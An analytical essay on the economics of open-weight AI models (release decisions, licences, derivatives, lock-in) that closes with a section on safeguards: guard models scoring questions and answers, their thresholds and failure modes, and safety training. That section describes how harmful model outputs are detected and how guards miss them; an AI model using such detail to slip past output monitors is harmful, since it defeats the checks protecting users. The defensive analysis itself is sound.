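Meta published its Llama models from February 2023 to April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a business reason in 2024, saying that Meta needed the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", as quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. But Meta could also avoid that dependence with a strong closed model of its own, so this reason could lapse once it had one.

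Users reported uneven quality and bugs in Llama 4, the last Llama series, which Meta blamed on software problems during the launch, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the series. It then rebuilt its AI organisation around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang.

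Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Muse Spark scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). At first Meta offered it only in its own apps and to selected partners through a private API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it harder to get than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

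On 10 August Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg accompanied the launch with a 6,500-word essay and complained that US restrictions helped foreign labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index three weeks later, and that Meta would not say whether it would release that model's weights.

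Meta's two October releases made the division clear. On 12 October it introduced its most capable models, which it offered through its API and its coding product, Muse Code (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert thinks this was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than the version Meta was selling (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3 (Aleinikov, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, 2026).

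Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert, products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and a company with revenue of more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether a developer may train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

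Habibi reported in January 2025 that developers are less likely to open a model the further it leads the best open one. In April 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it was ahead of most open models. In October, it published Muse Spark Open, which was behind several Chinese models. Meta also kept Muse Wonder closed. Lambert judged that model to be behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google, which would put it well ahead of any model people could then download. All three decisions fit Habibi's finding, but they are not independent tests because one company made them, and Habibi's percentages apply to a different benchmark.

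Llama 3.1 is harder to explain. Meta released the weights when it was the company's best model and only 71 days behind the closed frontier. Raschka gives no comparable figure for Muse Spark, so Meta may have been no closer to the frontier when it closed its models in 2026 than when it opened them in 2024. Meta had not taken the lead either, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top six places on the Intelligence Index in late October.

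Advertising income cannot explain the change, because Meta had it in both years. A more likely cause is that Meta now had AI products to sell, including a paid API and subscriptions. It still tried to make AI models cheap, pricing the closed Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and Zuckerberg attacked the "very high margins" of other developers, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. A company with another source of income can therefore put pressure on rivals' prices without releasing model weights.

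### The other American developers and Mistral

OpenAI has changed direction more than once. In 2019 it withheld GPT-2 for nine months before publishing it. It kept GPT-3 and its later flagships closed, then returned to open weights in August 2025 with the gpt-oss models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved this release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which followed two days later.

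Google also publishes models weaker than its best. It makes the open Gemma models by distillation, training these smaller models on the answers of the larger, closed Gemini. Earlier Gemma licences let Google restrict use remotely. Lambert noted in the Harvard lecture that Gemma 4 came out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anthropic offers its Claude models only through its own products, its API and approved partners.

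Nvidia has the clearest reason to release open weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, argues that Nvidia wants to sell as much hardware as possible and that its chip margins can pay for its open Nemotron models. IBM similarly sells consulting and software around its small Granite models.

By the same argument, Amazon should have released open-weight models early, since it rents out computers on which customers run models. But in 2025 the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon published Ergo a year later. Its cloud business gave it the same reason to publish in both years, so something else must explain the timing. Perhaps Amazon had concluded that it could not earn much by selling a model six months behind the best. It may also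 have seen an opening for an American alternative to Chinese models.

Three smaller companies have built their strategies around open weights:

- Mistral, in France, presents openness as a way for the country to gain sovereignty in AI through international collaboration, according to *Beyond the Binary*. It announced its Large 4 model in mid-October 2026 with a score of 38 and published the weights later.
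- Reflection, an American start-up, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week. Meta published a stronger model before either company had its weights out.
- Thinking Machines, also American, published a model called Inkling and sells a service for adapting models to customers' needs. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay written before Meta's October releases, considers this a promising reason to keep publishing, but doubts whether the service can make a profit.

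### Why Chinese developers publish

With few exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China. RedMonk attributes this partly to state support. The Chinese government sees open weights as a way to reach its goal of leading in AI by 2030, and an $8 billion national fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A subsidised company can afford to publish a model that brings in little money.

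US export controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish weights. The controls limit the advanced chips these companies can buy, so a developer may have too few to serve all the customers it could attract. It then loses less by letting other companies run its model. Publishing weights also helps it reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own machines.

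These explanations account for why so many of the open developers are Chinese, but they don't replace distance to the frontier as a reason for releasing weights. Amazon, Meta and Mistral don't receive Chinese subsidies, and Amazon and Meta have enormous numbers of chips, yet all three also publish models that trail the best. National policy also cannot explain why four companies with the same government have moved in different directions.

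DeepSeek has loosened its licence terms over time, while Moonshot has tightened its terms by adding a revenue clause to the licence for Kimi K3. Lambert says such clauses let developers collect a share of what other companies earn by selling access. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, but its licence for GLM-5.3, two months later, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion.

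Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases. It released Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then published a 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) In mid-November, Bloomberg reported, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If the claim is right, Alibaba closed its best model as it reached the frontier, much as Meta had done. If Qwen4-Max is in fact well behind, Alibaba is a laggard that chose to stay closed. In either case, Alibaba has cloud services to sell alongside an open model.

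The strongest test would come if a Chinese developer built a model that clearly beat Claude and GPT. *Open Weight Durability* predicts that the developer would not release the weights. If it released them anyway, that would strongly support the explanations based on state policy and chip shortages.

### How the four predictions score

In the table, a developer fits the first prediction if it led and kept its best model closed, or trailed and published it. The test for the second is whether the company had another business that an open model would help.

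| Developer | Release record | Laggards open | Complement | Access first | Closes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama open; best Muse models closed, older one open | Fits | Does not fit | Fits since 2026 | Fits |
| OpenAI | Flagships closed; gpt-oss open | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic | Claude closed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Google | Gemini closed; Gemma open | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Cannot tell |
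| Nvidia | Nemotron open | Fits | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Amazon | Ergo open | Fits | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Mistral | Large 4 open | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Reflection | Beam announced as open | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling open | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| DeepSeek | Main models open | Fits | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
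| Moonshot | Kimi open, stricter licence since K3 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Z.ai | GLM open, stricter licence since 5.3 | Fits | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models open; Qwen4-Max closed | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits | Fits |

Eleven of the 13 companies fit the first prediction, and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since only three companies were clearly at the frontier and the other ten are mostly on the list because they publish models. A trailing company that kept its model closed would attract little attention and probably be missing from the list. Still, the result would have been different if any of the three leaders had published its best model.

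Comparing similar companies is a better test of the second prediction. Google and Amazon both sell cloud computing, but Google is at the frontier and keeps Gemini closed, while Amazon is six months behind and published Ergo's weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish their weights, though they have no obvious complement as large as Google's or Amazon's. A company's position in the race therefore explains more of these decisions than its complement does. A complement may still help a company pay for open releases, and Nvidia's is probably the most durable reason for openness on the list.

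There is reasonably good evidence that developers of recent models sell access before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a product in October and released the weights by 4 November, as it had promised. Alibaba has increasingly put its models on its API first, according to *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a blog post from mid-2026. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often 100 days or more for American ones, if they publish at all. It says these delays used to be for safety reviews but are now more likely to be commercial. By contrast, Meta published some early Llama models on the day it announced them.

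Most developers have not yet faced the situation the fourth prediction describes. OpenAI closed its models as they became commercially valuable, and Moonshot's revenue clause looks like a response to companies earning money from its work. DeepSeek would count against the prediction if it had lost many customers to inference providers and still loosened its terms, but no figures show whether it did.

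Developers of closed models have a lot of revenue to protect. In Nagle's study, closed models accounted for nearly 96% of revenue and close to 80% of usage on OpenRouter, even though that service attracts people who like to switch between models.

### Forecasts and later explanations

Xu and colleagues mention Muse Spark and gpt-oss as signs that a developer's openness depends on its competitive position, but the version of their paper that mentions them appeared after both models came out. Such decisions are easy to explain afterward, by saying that a developer closed its models because it had caught up or opened them because it had fallen behind. Testing the explanation therefore requires a measure of competitive position that does not depend on the decision itself.

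Habibi's finding is better evidence because it came before the releases. The same is true of part of *Open Weight Durability*, which said before October that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Meta then kept its new leading model closed and published an older one, as that account would suggest. But Meta had already promised in August to publish the older model, Muse Spark 1.2, so that release could be predicted without any theory.

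*Open weights are quietly closing up* made the bolder forecast that within about a year, developers might no longer release most of the best models in families that had been open. This has not happened so far, and Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon have all published strong models since. The post was more accurate about licences, which have become stricter at Moonshot and Z.ai and were strict from the start for Muse Spark Open. The forecast year is not over, however, and Qwen4-Max is the kind of case the post described.

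### Recruitment, belief and regulation

Developers may also publish models to attract researchers, who like to see their work in use. *Open Weight Durability* lists the prestige of open models among the conditions for their continued release. Prestige may help start-ups recruit, but Meta hired an expensive new team in 2025 and 2026 and put it to work on a closed model, so a company that could pay so well evidently did not need openness to recruit.

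Sincere belief in openness is harder to rule out. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", and by July 2025 he was writing about the risks of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Wang said in October 2026 that Meta was "still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). These statements may all be honest, but Meta's policy changed far more between 2024 and 2026 than its stated belief did, so belief alone is a poor guide to what it will release.

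The EU's AI Act might give companies another reason to release model weights, because it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, says that Meta's decision aligns with this exemption. But the exemption probably had little effect on the release of Muse Spark Open, because Meta's restrictive licence means the model is not truly open source. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer, a small model released under Apache 2.0, is more likely to benefit.

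### Protecting revenue or preventing misuse?

A leading developer has the most paying customers to lose, and its model could do the most harm if misused. Protecting revenue and preventing misuse therefore both predict that leaders will keep their models closed and laggards will release their weights. Wang gave both kinds of reason when he said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for "security and performance". To tell the two motives apart, we need cases where they would lead to different decisions.

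OpenAI said in 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2 because people might use it to produce spam and offensive text. The company had no commercial API that an open release would have undercut, so fear of misuse explains the decision better than revenue does, although withholding the model also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model supports the same conclusion. According to RedMonk, the company declined to release it to the public because the model could make finding and exploiting software flaws trivially easy. A company that cared only about revenue would have kept the weights private but sold access as widely as possible, whereas Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access too.

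The gpt-oss release points more towards revenue. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how well it could help with practical biology problems that might matter for making a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other open-weight models did about as well. The test covered only one kind of risk, and the closed model may have been much better at, for example, attacking computer systems. But if biological misuse had been the main concern, OpenAI would have had little reason to release one model's weights and withhold the other's.

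Habibi suggested that a company far ahead might support rules against open models to weaken its competitors. When US officials floated restrictions on Chinese models in July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open models. OpenAI and Google, which both keep their best models closed, signed it a day after the first signatories. Their signatures count against the idea that leaders want to suppress open competitors, though signing a popular letter commits them to little. Anthropic did not sign with either group. Its absence could reflect safety concerns or competitive interest, since it has long warned about the risks of open weights and also competes with open models.

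Meta's case is the hardest to interpret. Wang told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark closed after early training revealed heightened risks, including biological ones. Six months later, Meta published a newer version of the model, which it said had additional safety training and met the thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. A company worried about misuse would do the same if its safeguards had improved.

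The commercial account fits just as well. Meta published the model three days after it had a better one to sell, and it reserved the right to charge large companies. Meta still gave up something of commercial value, though, since Aleinikov puts the published model's cost at $0.84 per task, against about $2 for its Chinese competitors.

Muse Wonder may eventually help show whether Meta withholds weights to protect revenue or to prevent misuse. Meta says it has strengthened the model's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, but it has not said whether it will publish the weights. If the model passes Meta's safety tests but stays closed until a newer model replaces it, revenue will be the better explanation. Misuse will be the better explanation if Meta keeps the model closed because it failed those tests, even after it stops earning money. Zuckerberg has said Meta's independent board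 will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Outsiders could tell the motives apart much more easily if the board also reported on the models that Meta decides not to publish.

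## Who builds on open-weight models, and what ties them to one?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies and individuals decide what to build with them. In the PC market, programs written by outside developers made Windows hard to leave because they did not run on rival systems. Whether outside work also makes an AI model hard to leave depends on who does it, how they earn money, and how much they would have to redo if they switched models.

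### How outsiders earn money from free weights

Inference providers such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI have the simplest business, charging customers by the million tokens. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that OpenRouter customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 providers, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, so they hardly competed. Providers of an open model all sell the output of the same files, and much of their software is also free and shared, so they compete on speed and price. In the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86.

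OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credit its customers buy. According to Mozilla, the payments company Stripe agreed to acquire OpenRouter in August 2026, which suggests the business was promising.

Other companies charge for adapting models or keeping them running, as Thinking Machines does with its fine-tuning service. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle compares the firms that serve open models to Red Hat, which built a business on support and training for the free Linux system. There seems to be demand for such help. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints were the cost of computers (27%), security and compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%).

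Some outsiders shrink models to run on ordinary computers. They often publish them in the GGUF format, which the free program llama.cpp can run. By mid-2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Chip makers do similar work to help sell their hardware. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, many tuned for their own chips.

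Many of the remaining uploads probably come from students, researchers and hobbyists. They may gain skills or a reputation, but few sell anything.

### What the counts include

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in its summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as for Llama alone. Google's models had 82,506. The next most common starting point was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models.

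People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the total passed 170,000 by the end of November. That is about what the daily rate would produce. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000. Alibaba may have included other sites, such as China's ModelScope, or defined derivatives more loosely.

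These counts are possible because people who upload a model can name the one they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

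A derivative count has several gaps:

- It leaves out models that companies fine-tune and keep to themselves, which may include most of the commercially valuable ones.
- It misses derivatives whose makers did not name the original.
- It treats a careful medical model and an abandoned experiment as equals. In Hugging Face's summer data, 85.6% of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.
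- It can include compressed copies, which add convenience but no new abilities. If Hugging Face's total includes all the GGUF versions, they make up 19% of Qwen's derivatives.
- It says little about use through inference providers, where a model can have many customers and few derivatives.

Download counts offer partial evidence about the use of open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, recorded weekly from June 2020 to August 2025. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used its accompanying dashboard and found that Chinese models received over 45% of 2025 downloads among recently uploaded models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

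But download counts overstate the importance of small models. Automated software tests download the same small files repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. Those with more than 100 billion, which include nearly all the models that compete with the frontier, account for 1%.

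The figures also vary with how researchers clean the data. Praas and colleagues put downloads of small Qwen2.5 models at more than 750 million in 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 325 million for the whole Qwen family up to September 2025, after removing suspicious spikes from the earlier part of its data. The ranking of families is therefore more reliable than the totals.

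### What a builder has to redo

An application that only sends requests to a model is fairly easy to move to another one. OpenRouter gives customers one interface for more than 500 models, so switching can require changing only the model name in the code. Testing takes longer, because a company may have spent months adjusting its prompts to suit one model, and the same prompts can work worse on another. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, this accumulated experience keeps the customer loyal.

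Switching models is harder for a company that has fine-tuned one. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to fit particular layers, so the extra weights are of little use with a different model. The company can still reuse its training examples and tests, which are often the expensive part.

| Product | What the builder redoes to switch | What its customers must do |
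|---|---|---|
| Windows program | Rewrites the parts that rely on Windows | Use a computer with the other system |
| Console game | Rewrites it for other hardware and usually needs another licence | Own the other console |
| Application that calls a model | Changes the connection, then revises and tests prompts | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeats the training and tests the result | Nothing, if the builder runs it for them |

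The last column matters most for network effects. A software company that left Windows lost its customers, because they had Windows computers. People who use an AI product do not need to know which model runs it, so a builder can change models and keep its customers. A popular model therefore does not give builders access to customers they could not reach with another model.

A widely used model still attracts tutorials, bug fixes and compressed versions, and a new builder can more easily find people who know its quirks. But much of this carries over to other models, because programs such as llama.cpp run many families. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives had documentation containing the words "automatically generated" or a close variant, which they attribute to common fine-tuning packages. Builders who use the same packages for several families have less reason to stay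 with one.

Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, while 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones.

### How quickly builders have moved

Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 prominent language models and measured each model family's monthly share of new derivatives. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies in formats such as GGUF, so their figures reflect real adaptation better than the raw totals do.

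Mistral's share of new derivatives was 57% in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The lead passed through three companies in little more than two years. No console maker lost its position that fast without releasing a new generation of hardware, and Windows kept its lead over other PC operating systems for decades.

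Customers of inference providers moved faster still. Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data in January 2025. By August, none of them was among the ten most used open models, the only ones the data include. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens in January 2026.

People who alter weights seem to stay with a model longer than people who only call one. Llama kept about a tenth of new derivatives through a year in which Meta released little, although it had nearly vanished from OpenRouter's list. But the two groups also have different needs, since fine-tuners often prefer small models that they can afford to train, while OpenRouter's customers can rent the largest. DeepSeek had the opposite pattern to Llama, with up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens in June 2025 but a small share of derivatives.

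### Why so many customers stayed with closed models

Nagle and Yue found that many customers stayed with closed models even when a better and cheaper open one was available, which suggests that switching is difficult or expensive for some of them. For each closed model used on OpenRouter from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a test and cost less. Where they found one, they calculated how much customers would have saved by moving all their use to it.

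For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got far more use than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. Qwen also scored higher on a programming test and on a test of graduate-level science questions, where it got 0.75 against GPT-4.1's 0.67.

Depending on the test and the rule for choosing a replacement, customers could have cut their total spending by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025:

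0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion in unused savings

This estimate depends heavily on OpenRouter's customers being typical, but the service handled at most about 1% of the market. The calculation also compares prices per token, although models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. The test scores leave out qualities that customers may notice, such as reliability. Nagle and Yue point out that newer, cheaper closed models would have provided part of the savings. The estimate is best read as the combined value of everything their data did not capture, from real differences in quality to habit.

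Switching costs can explain much of why small customers stay with closed models despite the higher price. Suppose a company uses a billion tokens a month at the average closed-model price. Moving to an open model at the average open price would cut its monthly bill from $1,860 to $230. If the engineers' time for testing cost $30,000, the company would need about 18 months to recover it, and better open and closed models would appear long before then. A company that used 100 times as many tokens would recover the same cost in less than a week.

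Nagle and Yue also mention security worries, the wish for an established supplier to hold responsible, and ignorance of the alternatives. Some managers told them they feared an open model would expose their data, although a company can run one entirely on its own computers. These factors give well-known suppliers market power, but they are not a network effect because they don't make a model more useful as more people use it.

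The habit of staying with one model also seems to have weakened since. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek handled more text requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 than any other developer, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place, and eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so companies that buy directly from a developer may have switched less.

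### Licences that claim a share

Console makers collected a royalty on each game. Moonshot has tried something similar with the revenue clause in Kimi K3's licence, and Muse Spark Open's licence has a comparable clause.

Such a clause is aimed at businesses that can barely afford it. If an inference provider charges $1 per million tokens and spends $0.90 to serve them, a 20% royalty, the rate Nintendo charged, would turn its $0.10 profit into a $0.10 loss. To keep its $0.10 profit, the provider would have to raise its price to $1.25. Nintendo's publishers paid because they had no easier way to reach the owners of its console. An inference provider can offer another model instead, and DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's come with no such charge.

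The royalty therefore cannot exceed the model's advantage over the best free alternative. For K3 that advantage may be substantial. The model's size also helps Moonshot, because 2.8 trillion parameters are impractical to run on local machines, as RedMonk notes, so most people will use K3 through a limited number of providers that Moonshot can identify.

Licence terms constrain the people who make derivatives much less. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and its direct descendant, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma, for instance, often carried Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which lack the restrictions on use that Google then imposed. Some of these changes probably broke the original licence, perhaps because the people who made them never read it.

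### Do complementors go where they can earn?

The fifth prediction was that outside work would concentrate on popular models with generous terms, rather than on whatever interested unpaid contributors.

Inference providers fit the prediction well. They concentrate on a few popular models, and the 16 providers of DeepSeek-V3 could sell access to it without owing DeepSeek anything. Their revenue was small, however. Among the leading developers on OpenRouter, open models brought in about $142,000 in one week of September 2025 and closed models brought in $4.2 million. If open models' 4.18% share of OpenRouter's revenue also applied to Nagle and Yue's estimate of the whole market, providers of open models would have taken in about $1.5 billion in 2025.

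The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's 2026 report, puts open models at 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. These figures are so close to Nagle and Yue's averages that they probably come from the same data, and they predate the growth in open-model use on OpenRouter in 2026. Neither set of figures includes what application makers earn from their own customers, which could be far more.

The makers of derivatives fit less well. Most uploads attract hardly any downloads, so few can earn money directly, and unpaid contributors may well make most public derivatives. But they concentrate on some models more than others. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's report attributes Qwen's popularity to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. All three would appeal to a business as much as to a hobbyist.

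A permissive licence does not seem essential, because Llama led in 2024 under Meta's own terms. Those terms required nothing of most small companies, so K3 is a better test of whether a royalty drives builders away. K3 quickly became popular on Hugging Face after its release in July 2026, but that popularity is measured in likes, which are free and weak evidence of paying customers.

The prediction is therefore right about where outsiders go but only partly right about why. It holds best for companies that sell access and worst for public derivatives, whose makers seem to have motives closer to those of Linux's occasional contributors than to those of Nintendo's publishers.

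### How far the word "platform" applies

theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that Qwen could become a lasting standard, because a family with models of every size lets developers grow without leaving it. Qwen's share of derivatives supports this view so far. It stayed above 40% from May 2025 to early 2026 and was still rising at the end. Outsiders have also built large products on Chinese models. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of them, 华尔街见闻 reported.

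But Alibaba was releasing more good small models than anyone else during this time, so builders had reason to choose Qwen even if nobody else used it. Llama looked like a standard in 2024 but lost most of its share within 18 months. Network effects around open-weight models are probably real but weak, since they slow a popular family's decline without preventing it.

An open-weight model is thus a platform, because outside firms build on it, and the theory predicts reasonably well where those firms gather, but its predictions that rest on lock-in do not hold up. A developer cannot count on an early lead in users to protect it from a better model, and it has little room to raise fees once builders have arrived. Releasing weights now to profit from captive builders later, as console makers did by selling cheap machines, is a poor plan unless the developer also sells something builders cannot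 get elsewhere. A clearer test will come when another developer offers better small models than Qwen's on equally generous terms. If builders stay with Qwen for years after that, its network effects are stronger than the record so far suggests.

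## Who adds safeguards to open-weight models?

The developer of a closed model runs the safeguards as well as the model. Meta, for example, adds filters around the Muse Spark models in its own apps to catch what their training misses. According to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta tested one version without safeguards and could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

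Meta cannot run filters on the copies of Muse Spark Open that other people download, so it gave the model extra safety training to resist misuse without them. The model card, which describes the model to its users, still recommends "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case", in a passage that Lambert quotes. Meta announced that seven services would offer access to the model from the first day and that four sites would carry the weights. Companies that run the model for customers or build products on it could add filters, but the model card does not require them to.

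### One request with a guard before and after the model

Suppose a garden centre runs a chatbot on an open-weight model, and a customer asks how poisonous a pesticide is. A guard model reads the question first and estimates that it is unlikely to be harmful, so the chatbot's software passes it to the main model, which starts answering. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) warn in *HaloGuard 2.0* that such an answer can turn, several paragraphs later, into instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The guard model cannot catch this when it checks the question, because the question is harmless.

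A second kind of guard reads the question and the answer together. One example, Astroware AI's HaloGuard 2.0, updates its harm score after every token of the answer. It raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Scores of 0.10, 0.72 and 0.81 would therefore raise an alarm, but 0.10, 0.72 and 0.40 would not. The higher limit catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful. The chatbot's software can then cut the answer off, replace the rest with something safe, or send it to a person for review.

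Many other guards score only finished answers, so the chatbot must either make the customer wait or show text before the guard has checked it.

An output guard can also fail by judging the question instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful. A guard trained on ordinary data handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Almost every harmful answer in that data was harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training without using later tokens. Lenin and colleagues retrained it on 106,043 answers designed to correct this, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. The averaged guard raised 38% fewer false alarms.

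### Guards that follow a company's own rules

Many guards learn a fixed list of harms, which a company can change only by retraining the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead checks text against the company's own written policy and explains its verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. A company could also adapt its policy to local law. A German company might forbid Nazi symbols, which are mostly illegal to display in Germany but legal in the United States. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

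Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the model produces one raw score for "yes" and one for "no", then converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", s is about 0.88. By default, the guard treats any s above 0.5 as a yes. A company that cares more about missed harm than about false alarms can set a lower limit.

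### Rules, safety training and shared data

Simpler filters follow rules that a programmer writes. They can block certain words, delete credit card numbers or give a fixed reply to any question about medicine. Nvidia's free NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets companies combine such rules with guard models. Rules are predictable and take little computing power, but they miss whatever the programmer did not foresee.

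Further safety training changes the main model, for example by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals. These changes stay with the weights when someone copies them, whereas a filter protects only the product that includes it. But safety training can make a model slightly worse at other tasks. Lambert thinks it lowered Muse Spark Open's score on the Intelligence Index by about one point.

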